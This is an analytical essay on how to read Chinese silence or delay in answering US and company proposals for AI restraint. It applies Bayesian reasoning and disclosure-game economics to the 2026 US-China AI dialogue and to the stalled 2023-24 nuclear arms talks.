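# How to interpret Chinese non-response to US proposals for AI restraint

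## What counts as a non-response

Since 2023, US and Chinese officials have talked about limiting the dangers of AI together. Sometimes the US government or a US company proposes a limit and China does not match it. Slow administration, concern for status, distrust of American motives or a different view of the danger can all lead to this. Observers often take it as proof of bad faith, concluding that Beijing wants the other side to hold back while its own developers carry on. A government may stop making offers if it wrongly sees bad faith, or end up restraining only itself if it wrongly rules bad faith out.

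A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether China has failed to respond. After President Donald Trump visited China from May 13 to 15, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed on May 19 that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by July 10 at the latest if counted from the end of the visit. As of July 22, the talks had not begun and Beijing had made no further public comment, according to *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

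The same Reuters story gives good reason to doubt that China had turned the offer down. Five people told Reuters that the talks would take place in September, and one said that Chinese authorities were still deciding whom to send. Five Chinese government bodies did not immediately answer Reuters' faxes, but the White House, the State Department and the Treasury did not answer its questions either. Washington had not been much more formal in May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not officially announced the dialogue when Beijing confirmed it. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

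Anyone who wrote in July that China had refused talks was proved wrong about two months later. On September 20 the two countries' trade delegations discussed AI in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that within a week the governments had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.

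### Kinds of restraint initiative

A restraint initiative is a proposal or unilateral step to limit how people build, release or use AI, which its maker hopes others will match. Both governments and companies make them. There are several kinds, and a state owes a different sort of answer to each.

A state that takes a unilateral step binds itself and asks for nothing in return, so strictly speaking nobody owes it a reply. Another state can match the step with a statement of its own, or just by behaving the same way. The United States took such a step in 2022, when it committed itself to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. But Beijing has had a request to answer since May 2024, when a State Department official publicly urged China to match the pledge, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies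 (RSIS) in Singapore.

In a conditional offer ("we will if you will"), the proposer's own step depends on the answer, so the other side owes a yes, a no or different terms. Letting the offer lapse has the same practical result as a no. The clearest example of something like this is a Chinese nuclear proposal. In February 2024, Beijing called on the states with the largest nuclear arsenals to negotiate a treaty against using nuclear weapons first against one another, according to Reuters' *US questions China’s no-first-use nuclear call given buildup* (2024).

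When a text is open for signature, its sponsor (the state or body that drafted it) publishes it and invites others to join. The State Department did this in February 2023 with a declaration containing twelve sets of best practices for military AI (*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, 2023). By that November, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). A state that stays off such a list owes no explanation and can usually sign later, so its absence on a given day is a fairly weak sign of refusal. After a summit in A Coruña, Spain, produced a text on military AI in February 2026, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsements that month, while the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names.

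A government can accept an invitation to talk while rejecting every limit the other side has in mind. Chinese officials, for example, came to Geneva for the first AI talks with the US in May 2024 and used them to protest against US restrictions on China's AI sector.

Some appeals come from companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown. China's foreign ministry commented two days later when asked at a press conference, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). It owed Anthropic no formal answer, because a company can promise only its own conduct. Even if the Chinese government had liked the idea, it would have needed to take it up with someone else.

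### Five things that pass for "no response"

A non-response is the absence of an acceptance, a matching step or a counter-proposal within the time the proposer expected. The proposer sets that time frame, and the other side may not have agreed to it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, pointed out that China never officially confirmed Bessent's four to eight weeks. A proposer who names an early date can therefore create a non-response even if the other side hasn't decided anything.

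Even an agreed date can leave room for argument over whether a dialogue is late. After the September summit, the White House said the next round would take place "by November" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua wrote "in November". The dialogue was still to come on November 11, according to an account of Bessent's remarks in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). It was therefore late on a strict reading of the American wording but on time under the Chinese wording.

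Officials and reporters apply "no response", or some near equivalent, to at least five sorts of conduct:

- Silence, where the government makes no public comment, as in June and most of July 2026.
- Postponement, where it puts the answer off. Washington does this too. In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, then the top US arms control official, told senators that China's no-first-use proposal would have to go through the interagency process, in which US departments settle a common position.
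- Refusal with reasons. Guo's comment on the Amodei essay comes close: he objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together.
- A counter-proposal, where the government offers something else instead.
- Matching in practice without announcement. In July 2026 Chinese authorities were considering curbs on foreign access to the strongest Chinese models, at a time when Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the general public. If Beijing had quietly adopted such curbs, it would have taken a comparable step without ever presenting it as an answer.

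Under the definition above, only silence, postponement and refusal are non-responses. A counter-proposal is a response, and so is a matching step taken without an announcement, since reciprocity means answering with a step that is comparable in weight but not necessarily identical.

News coverage blurs these differences, as when three reports made different claims about the same Chinese conduct on nuclear arms control. Chinese and American officials met in Washington in November 2023. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the exchange "in-depth, candid and constructive" in *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023). The Americans suggested notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and arrangements to avoid clashes in space. By the following May, US officials were complaining that China had declined a second meeting and had given no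 "substantive response". Reuters shortened this to say that China had "not responded". Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) was headlined *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024) said that China had "rejected" efforts to resume talks.

Two of those articles also mention China's call for a no-first-use treaty. It is debatable whether this was a counter-proposal. It addressed none of the three American measures, and Jenkins said Washington had not heard such a proposal from China before. Still, it is hard to call China silent when it publicly asked for a different negotiation on the same weapons.

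The July 2026 story about the AI talks has a milder version of the problem. A reader who stopped at the line about Beijing not commenting would have mistaken a postponement for silence, because the news that officials were still choosing a delegation comes further down. Matching restraint without announcing it is the easiest response to miss, since reporters have no statement to quote.

### Who speaks for China

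It also matters which Chinese institution is silent. The foreign ministry speaks most often on AI abroad, frequently because a journalist has asked. Both the May confirmation and the September comment on Amodei's essay were answers to journalists' questions. The ministry's written statements can contain little detail. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described the ministry's one-page account of the September summit as "light on details".

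The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side at the 2024 Geneva talks, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance, according to Geopolitechs. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, played a supporting role, as did the science and industry ministries and the state planning commission. By September 2026 AI was also part of the economic talks, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation opposite Bessent.

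The commerce ministry comments on trade and on American accusations against Chinese firms. That same month, it said there was no basis for a US claim that Chinese developers were maliciously "distilling" American models, meaning extracting those models' capabilities to build up their own models.

The party leadership ranks above all these bodies. Xi, who heads both the Communist Party and the state, told Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 that the two countries should guard together against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A statement at that level outweighs anything a spokesperson says at a briefing. Statements by state media and scholars carry less weight than either. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", which is useful evidence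 of mood but does not count as the government's answer.

### The record from 2023 to November 2026

The table covers only AI. It includes several texts from third countries so that China's choices on them can be compared with its answers to Washington.

| Date | Who proposed what | What China did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea: call to action on military AI | Endorsed it, as did the US | RSIS |
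| November 2023 | Britain: declaration at the AI Safety Summit | Supported it, as did the US | RSIS |
| May 2024 | US government: call to match its pledge on human control of nuclear weapons | Affirmed the principle jointly with the US in November 2024 | Geopolitechs |
| May 2024 | Both governments: talks on AI risk in Geneva | Attended; the two sides held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years | AI Safety in China |
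| September 2024 | Netherlands and South Korea: second text on military AI | Did not endorse it; the US did | RSIS |
| February 2026 | A Coruña summit: third text on military AI | Did not endorse it; nor did the US | RSIS |
| May 2026 | Both presidents: government talks on AI, which the US hoped to start in four to eight weeks | Confirmed the agreement on May 19; no further public comment by July 22 | AsiaOne |
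| September 12, 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive: appeal for a global slowdown | Foreign ministry criticized "fearmongering" on September 14 | ABC News |
| September 20, 2026 | Both governments: AI discussions alongside trade talks in New York | Took part | Xinhua |
| September 26, 2026 | Both governments: regular AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Xinhua |
| November 19, 2026 | US president: closer cooperation in areas including "super intelligence", his term for AI | Xi called for coordination on AI security risks | Xinhua |

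Four of the eleven rows clearly contain a non-response: the two military texts that China did not endorse, the lack of a Chinese response in the summer of 2026, and the comment on the Anthropic essay. The United States also did not endorse one of the two military texts.

### Five explanations

Analysts can explain a Chinese non-response in at least five ways.

- Bad faith means professing interest in mutual restraint while intending to let only the other side bear it. A government acting this way would use talks, or silence, to win time for its own developers.
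- Slow administration means that the ministries and the party leadership have not yet settled on an answer. The eventual answer could be yes or no, but nobody has the authority to give it yet.
- Status is about who wrote a text and who appears to be accepting it. Chinese leaders might reject from Washington a limit that they would happily sponsor themselves.
- Distrust of American motives means suspecting that a limit would lock in the US lead, especially while Washington keeps its export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials who feel this way may want restraint and still refuse the particular offer.
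- A different reading of the risk means that Chinese officials find the danger in question remote, or less pressing than some other danger. They then have little reason to accept a costly limit, however sincere the proposer is.

Several of these causes can act at once. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that China would want reciprocity and would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to AI Safety in China. That objection reflects both concern about status and distrust, and officials who share it would probably also take longer to agree on a reply. An analyst will rarely find a single cause for a particular silence, and has to ask how much each cause contributed.

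## How much silence can prove

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30% probability of bad faith gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. For silence, an analyst estimates how often a government acting in bad faith would leave an offer unanswered and divides that by how often a government not acting in bad faith would.

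If two explanations predict silence equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and silence doesn't change the odds between them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) calls a signal "neutral" when it is equally likely in every possible state of the world. Diplomatic silence is often close to neutral, because all five explanations for a Chinese non-response predict it. A government that wants to exploit the other side's restraint may well say nothing, and so may one whose ministries are still arguing.

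### A worked example

Suppose the US government proposes a limit on AI and gets no answer of any kind from Beijing for three months. The analyst first estimates the probability that each explanation is the main influence on how Beijing handles the proposal, then estimates how likely three months without an answer would be if that explanation were correct. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Main cause | Probability before | Chance of no answer in three months | Product | Probability after |
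|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 35% |
| Slow administration | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 18% |
| Status | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 8% |
| Distrust of American motives | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Different reading of the risk | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 18% |

The products add up to 0.77, the overall chance of getting no answer. Dividing each product by 0.77 gives the last column. The probability of bad faith has risen from 30% to about 35%.

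The odds form gives the same result. The four other causes have a combined probability of 0.70 and contribute 0.50 to the total probability of silence, so the average chance of silence under them is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.71, or roughly 1.26. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 by 1.26 gives odds of 0.54, which is a probability of 35%.

Assuming a stronger link between bad faith and silence makes little difference. Even if a government acting in bad faith were certain to stay silent, the probability of bad faith given silence would reach only 37.5%, because the other causes also produce silence often.

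A reply would have been more informative than silence. On these numbers, a reply within three months would have cut the probability of bad faith from 30% to 13%, because only one bad-faith government in ten would have sent one. This assumes that such governments rarely reply, which is doubtful when they lose nothing by replying.

The starting probabilities affect the conclusion far more than the silence. An analyst who began at 60% for bad faith, keeping the other causes in the same proportions, would end at about 65%, and one who began at 10% would end at about 12%. Three months of silence would give two analysts who disagreed about China in January almost no reason to agree in April. Each may still feel vindicated, since both expected the silence.

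In this example, five silences would raise the probability of bad faith from 30% to about 56%, which is still short of proof. Even that increase requires the silences to be independent, meaning that each proposal's chance of getting an answer doesn't depend on what happened to the others. In practice, they rarely are. If one unresolved argument in Beijing is holding up replies to five American proposals, an analyst who treats each silence as separate evidence is counting the same delay five times.

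### When an answer is easy

Silence is stronger evidence of bad faith if an answer would have been quick and easy to give. Suppose Washington asks only for the name of an official who will take calls about AI accidents. One ministry could reply within days without accepting a limit on anything, so silence is much less likely under the innocent explanations. Say the chance of no answer in three months drops to 0.2 for slow administration, 0.3 for status, 0.4 for distrust and 0.2 for a different reading of the risk, but is still 0.8 for bad faith. Silence then raises the probability of bad faith from 30% to 56%. One unanswered easy question is as strong evidence of bad faith in this case as five independent unanswered hard ones.

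A government acting in bad faith wants to look interested, so it has good reason to answer an easy question, and supplying a name commits it to nothing. If the chance of no answer under bad faith is only 0.2, silence lowers the probability of bad faith from 30% to 24%. An easy question is therefore a good test only if a government acting in bad faith would find it harder to answer than a sincere one would. Asking for a name probably doesn't meet that condition. Asking for something that would interfere with a secret plan to race ahead might, but such a request is rarely quick to answer.

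### Why silence might be damning after all

Economists have an argument for reading silence much more harshly. It comes from work on what sellers choose to tell buyers. They call the result "unravelling" because each reason for keeping quiet fails in turn.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box can hold up to 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but may not lie. A seller with three apples would do better to write "at least three" than nothing, so buyers conclude that a blank box is empty. By the same logic, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Sellers therefore do best to disclose the true number, even if it is low. Milgrom reached the same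 result with a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman leaves out is bad.

In the version for governments, willingness to accept a limit on AI replaces the apples. Suppose each government has a score from 0, if it would accept none of the limit, to 100, if it would accept and comply with all of it, and that every score is equally likely. Suppose also that each government knows its own score, can prove it without giving anything up, and wants Washington to believe the score is as high as possible, perhaps because Washington will restrain itself to match.

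1. Suppose that only governments scoring above 90 come forward with proof. The silent ones then score 45 on average, so Washington treats any silent government as a 45.
2. Governments scoring between 45 and 90 now lose by staying silent, and they come forward too. The average among those still silent drops to 22.5.
3. Governments between 22.5 and 45 then come forward for the same reason, and the average drops to about 11.
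4. This goes on until the only governments with nothing to gain from speaking are those that score 0.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* goes through the same steps with students who can reveal or hide their grades. Nobody needs to be unusually suspicious. Observers assume that each silent student has the average grade of those still silent, and the better students keep revealing theirs.

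People who say "if they were serious, they would have answered by now" are roughly arguing that the worked example badly overstates how often a well-meaning government would stay silent. If the average chance of silence under the four innocent causes were 0.05 instead of 0.71, then by Bayes' rule three months without an answer would raise the probability of bad faith from 30% to 89%.

One reply is that even complete unravelling would prove only that the silent government is unwilling to accept the limit, not that it is acting in bad faith. A government that considers the danger remote would also be very unwilling, without having deceived anybody. To conclude that Beijing meant to deceive the US, an analyst needs evidence that it professed an interest it did not have.

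The other reply is that the result holds only under demanding conditions. The sender must know its own position, and the receiver must know that it does. The sender must be able to disclose that position easily and prove it. It must also care about only one audience or want every audience to believe the same thing. Governments often fail to meet these conditions.

### The government may not have a position yet

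In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers would withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would not harm the firm's future earnings. One possibility is that the manager doesn't have the information. In the model as Smith presents it, investors cannot tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news, and the uninformed manager cannot credibly show ignorance.

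Suppose that half of the governments scored from 0 to 100 have not yet worked out where they stand, and that they would average 50 if they did. The unravelling then stops early. Governments that know their score reveal it if it is above about 41 and stay silent if it is lower. About seven in ten of the silent governments are undecided, and the rest are hiding a low score. Together they average about 41, so Washington should lower its estimate of a silent government from 50 to about 41, rather than to 0 as it would with full unravelling. If only one government in five is undecided, the estimate falls to about 31.

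A manager who doesn't know something is missing data, but a government may have all the data and still lack a position, because it has none until the ministries and the leadership agree on one. Beijing had not yet picked a delegation for the AI talks in July 2026, just as Washington had not yet settled its view of China's no-first-use proposal in 2024.

Dye's exception also helps governments hide a decision to refuse. A ministry can say that it is still studying the matter, and outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise. This excuse is more believable when real indecision is common. An analyst who accepts slow administration as a frequent cause of silence therefore also has to accept that some governments that seem slow are stalling.

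### Answering may be costly

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling also stops if disclosure has a cost. As Smith explains the model, a firm discloses only when the gain in its share price covers the cost, and investors know this. The threshold for disclosure is the score at which the gain over being grouped with the silent firms equals the cost.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If proving its willingness is as bad for a government as losing 20 points of Washington's good opinion, only governments that score above 40 will do it, and Washington should treat a silent one as a 20. The threshold is twice that loss, so if the loss is 50 points or more, no government comes forward and Washington learns nothing from silence.

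A government that would quite like mutual restraint can still have reasons to keep quiet about it. Proving restraint might require letting foreign inspectors into data centres or revealing details of military projects. Showing how badly it wants a deal also weakens its bargaining position. And if Beijing hopes to trade a limit on AI for looser export controls, agreeing to the limit early would give away that leverage.

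The cost of disclosure can also change. Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's model, points out that the threshold for disclosure falls with that cost, so a firm may later release information it withholds today. Something like this may have happened in 2026. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reported that American officials had hoped for at least one round of dedicated AI talks before Xi's trip to the United States on September 24. No such round took place, and the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel only during the trip. Perhaps Beijing had less to lose by agreeing at a summit that also dealt with trade than by making a separate AI agreement in July. But slow preparation would explain the timing equally well.

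### Other people are listening

A seller of apples wants every buyer to think that the box is full, but a government may want Washington to believe one thing and its own public, its companies or other countries to believe another. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study a sender who can say anything without direct penalty and whose statements nobody can check. They find that a second audience can make the sender more honest or can make honest talk impossible, an effect they call "subversion".

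Farrell and Gibbons judge whether a public statement can be honest by adding up what the sender gains or loses with each audience. Suppose that a willing government gains 3 if Washington learns it is willing, and loses 4 if nationalists at home learn it too. It would tell Washington the truth in private, but doing so in public would leave it 1 worse off, so there it would rather seem unwilling. Washington can work this out and should then give no weight to public statements on the subject, whether positive or negative. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that something similar affects treaty negotiations and summits, where making every statement public could leave only "vacuous posturing".

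They also show that a sender may prefer to stay "inscrutable". For example, if a boss has two candidates for one promotion and neither knows who will get it, both may stay with the firm, whereas an honest announcement would drive one of them away. Beijing could be in a similar position between Washington and countries that expect it to stand up to American pressure. Accepting a US proposal might disappoint those countries, while rejecting it would annoy Washington and might look reckless to everyone else.

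Governments responding to such proposals tend to make statements that fit any policy. On July 24, 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the US to implement the two leaders' consensus on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). A government that was eager, undecided, or planning to stall could have said this, so the statement's likelihood ratio is close to 1, even though it technically broke the silence.

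A party may also withhold good news because a rival could act on it. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm makes another party more likely to take an action that harms it. In some outcomes, the firm discloses moderately good news but hides the best. A government that is very keen on restraint could have the same problem. If a competitor sees that the government is about to slow down anyway, it has less reason to offer anything in return.

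### Willingness is hard to prove

The apple example assumes that the seller can't lie, and this assumption matters more for AI policy than it does for apples. Grossman limits the main argument to statements that someone can easily check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond, but not a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". Most of what governments say about their intentions on AI is closer to that kind of promise.

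Grossman also argues that, where checking is free, buyers will treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A foreign ministry's bare statement of interest would then count as silence, and if the unravelling argument were applied strictly, the lack of proof would count against its government. Washington often can't offer such proof either, so the same standard would make the US look insincere.

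The assumption that sellers cannot lie also excludes the behaviour that worries people about China, which is claiming in bad faith an interest that it does not have. A government willing to do that has no need to stay silent and may be among the first to say yes.

Milgrom also cautions that the buyer in the model can tell when the salesman is holding something back, as if the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". When Beijing doesn't reply, Washington usually can't tell whether there is an answer to withhold.

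### How people read silence in an experiment

Experimental evidence suggests that people read too little into silence, at least in a simple game. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders had private information that they could disclose or withhold, and receivers had to choose an action with or without it. The researchers also asked senders how they thought receivers would act, and asked receivers what they thought the withheld information was.

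Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, whereas unravelling predicts that they will end up disclosing nearly everything. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told, and they made this mistake in both their stated beliefs and their actions. Senders with bad news could therefore gain by hiding it, and they seem to have understood this.

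Observers sometimes read too little into silence. Without repeated feedback, many of these receivers gave silent senders too much credit. An American official who gives a silent government the benefit of the doubt could be making the same mistake, especially if the question was easy and it clearly had an answer ready.

But the experiment gives only limited guidance on how to read Beijing. The senders had the information, so the receivers should have been more suspicious of silence than they were. The same amount of suspicion could be too much for a government that has no position yet or would face serious consequences for stating one. The receivers also had no history of rivalry with the senders. Officials who already distrust China might well be too suspicious, and the experiment did not test people like them.

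The finding about feedback may matter more for diplomacy. Jin and colleagues found the lack of suspicion in receivers who got no repeated feedback on their guesses. Analysts of Chinese policy are usually in that position, because they seldom learn what a silent government was thinking. The summer of 2026 was an exception because an answer came within months, but outsiders still learned only that Beijing had agreed to talk, not why it had taken so long.

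## Bad faith: the case for it and the belief that confirms itself

A Chinese government acting in bad faith would gain most if the United States held back its AI developers while China's carried on. Openly refusing American proposals would undermine this, because Americans who favour restraint could no longer argue that China might follow. Accepting the proposals could subject China to deadlines and inspections. By saying little, Beijing could keep hopes of a deal alive, see what Washington gave up on its own, and continue developing AI.

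But a government that wanted mutual restraint might behave the same way. Suppose each country either restrains itself or races, and Chinese leaders rate the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Outcome | Rating if China is acting in bad faith | Rating if China wants mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Only the US restrains itself | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
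| Only China restrains itself | 1 | 1 |

The bad-faith government does better by racing whatever the US does. The other government should restrain itself only if it thinks the US probably will too. If p is the probability it assigns to American restraint, its own restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better only when p is above one half. At 40%, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so this government races too. The two would behave differently only if Chinese leaders became more confident of American restraint.

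### The case in 2025 and 2026

The fullest argument that China is acting in bad faith on AI comes from McGuire, who led US policy on the subject in President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he predicted that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists misusing a model. He estimates that China is about eight months behind. In his view, its leaders believe they can catch up, so they treat safety talks as a way to get American technology.

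McGuire's main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also cites chip smuggling, the copying of American models and China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control. He writes that Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and have blamed the Soviet Union's decline partly on its concessions.

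The Geneva meeting is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the two delegations in much the same way but concludes that the governments "expected to have different conversations about AI". A government that only wanted chips would have sent diplomats to complain about export controls, but so might one that saw the meeting as ordinary diplomacy and had a real grievance.

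Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write more bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that "Beijing intends to cheat." They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies didn't have to. China is also behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else down. If China were acting in bad faith in this way, it would sign a treaty rather than stall, so there would be no non-response to interpret.

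Some American politicians make a more general charge. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said of the party that "there's not a tradition of integrity and keeping commitments", according to the research firm Kharon. He was talking about the one-year trade truce between Trump and Xi, not AI.

Others only predict what China will do. On September 8, 2026, Bessent said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium five days later because "China will overlap us", as *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reports. Both predictions could be right even if Beijing has never deceived anyone, since a country that openly intends to keep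 building won't pause.

Someone can believe the worst about Chinese conduct and still favor talks. A self-described skeptic of broad cooperation, writing for Townhall (2026), accepts that Chinese companies "cheat, distill U.S. models, and steal AI chips", but wants the governments to coordinate on a narrow set of shared dangers. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten the party's rule, which would give Beijing a selfish reason to cooperate. Bessent was less categorical than his remark about pausing suggests. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported eight days after the remark that he was open to discussing shared risks with China.

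### The nuclear talks of 2023 and 2024

The closest precedent comes from nuclear arms control. On November 6, 2023, Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, led their delegations at a meeting in Washington, the first of its kind in nearly five years. The Americans made three proposals there, on missile launch notices, a crisis hotline and space.

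In January 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the top arms control official at the White House, said that Washington was "still waiting" to see whether China would respond, according to Hammer. By May 1 the State Department had publicly complained that China had not replied and had declined a second meeting. The Chinese embassy told the department to "stop its megaphone diplomacy" and said that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts.

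On July 17, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on a new round of talks, and blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. According to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024), he said China would keep communicating on arms control if the United States respected its "core interests". VOA's *PRC Suspends Nuclear Arms Talks With the United States*, a US government editorial, quotes State Department spokesperson Matthew Miller's reply that China had "chosen to follow Russia's lead" in refusing such talks while other disputes continued.

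China's arsenal was growing throughout. The Pentagon figures below are those that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, collected.

| Estimate published in | Chinese warheads | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2022 | More than 400 | Pentagon |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Pentagon |
| 2024 | More than 600 | Pentagon |
| 2025 | Low 600s through 2024 | Pentagon |
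| 2026 | About 620 | Kristensen and colleagues |

The Stockholm research institute SIPRI also estimates that China has around 620 nuclear warheads and says its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

American officials had understandable reasons to suspect bad faith. They had offered modest measures, heard nothing useful for months, and watched China add about 100 warheads a year. Chinese officials say that Pentagon reports exaggerate, but Kristensen and colleagues note that Beijing has barely acknowledged building three large new fields of missile silos. Meanwhile, Chinese experts were assuring Americans that China's nuclear policy hadn't changed.

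But the build-up was well under way before the 2023 meeting, and none of the three American proposals would have limited it. A government that was only playing for time had good reason to accept them, or at least to keep meeting, because it would have looked cooperative while it kept building. The Pentagon also judged that China produced warheads more slowly through 2024, the year of the silence and the suspension, than in previous years.

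The warhead projections are also unreliable. The Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's actual estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. More recent projections may have been too low. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2025 that China "has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made" (Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*).

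Another reading is that Lin meant what he said and Beijing was practicing linkage, which means making an answer on one subject depend on another. Beijing had recent grievances over Taiwan. Liang lists US approvals of $300 million in military electronics and support in December 2023, $75 million in February 2024, $300 million in F-16 parts on June 5 and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions on June 18. In April, Congress also appropriated $2 billion in military financing.

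This explains the July announcement better than it explains the months before. China had already declined the second meeting by May 1, without citing Taiwan in the reply that Hammer reports. It had attended the November 2023 meeting even though the Biden administration had notified Congress that August of its first offer of military financing to Taiwan. Perhaps the later sales exhausted Beijing's patience, or perhaps Beijing wanted to stop anyway and Taiwan was a respectable reason. Linking talks to other disputes isn't in itself a sign of bad faith, however. Washington did the same when it broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

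Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, thinks each side simply failed to get what it wanted from the talks. The Americans wanted to learn about China's present and future forces, and one senior official complained that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese apparently wanted some sign that Washington would stop treating China as a "strategic competitor", and saw none.

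Kulacki also describes an unofficial meeting of experts in Shanghai four months later. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese group, whose members said China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan. One of them said afterwards that he had "lost heart". The participants' views reached senior officials, and Kulacki thinks they very likely influenced the suspension. That is an inference, but it does explain why the silence started before the June arms sales. He also takes China's insistence on a session for young scholars as a sign of long-term interest in arms control. It may be, but a 90-minute session takes little effort, so an insincere government could have insisted on one too.

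Stalling alone doesn't explain China's later behaviour. In September 2024, two months after suspending the talks, China notified the United States and France before test-launching an intercontinental missile. The Americans had proposed this kind of launch notice, and China gave it without an agreement. But it did not notify Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer to the launch site, and a single notice does not establish a regular practice.

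In October 2026, CNN reported that China had been the first to suggest that the two countries visit each other's nuclear sites, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the reports did not match the facts, according to RT (2026), a Russian state outlet. On October 15, the Chinese embassy in Washington still said that the US had to create the conditions for arms control talks by respecting China's key interests, according to Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026).

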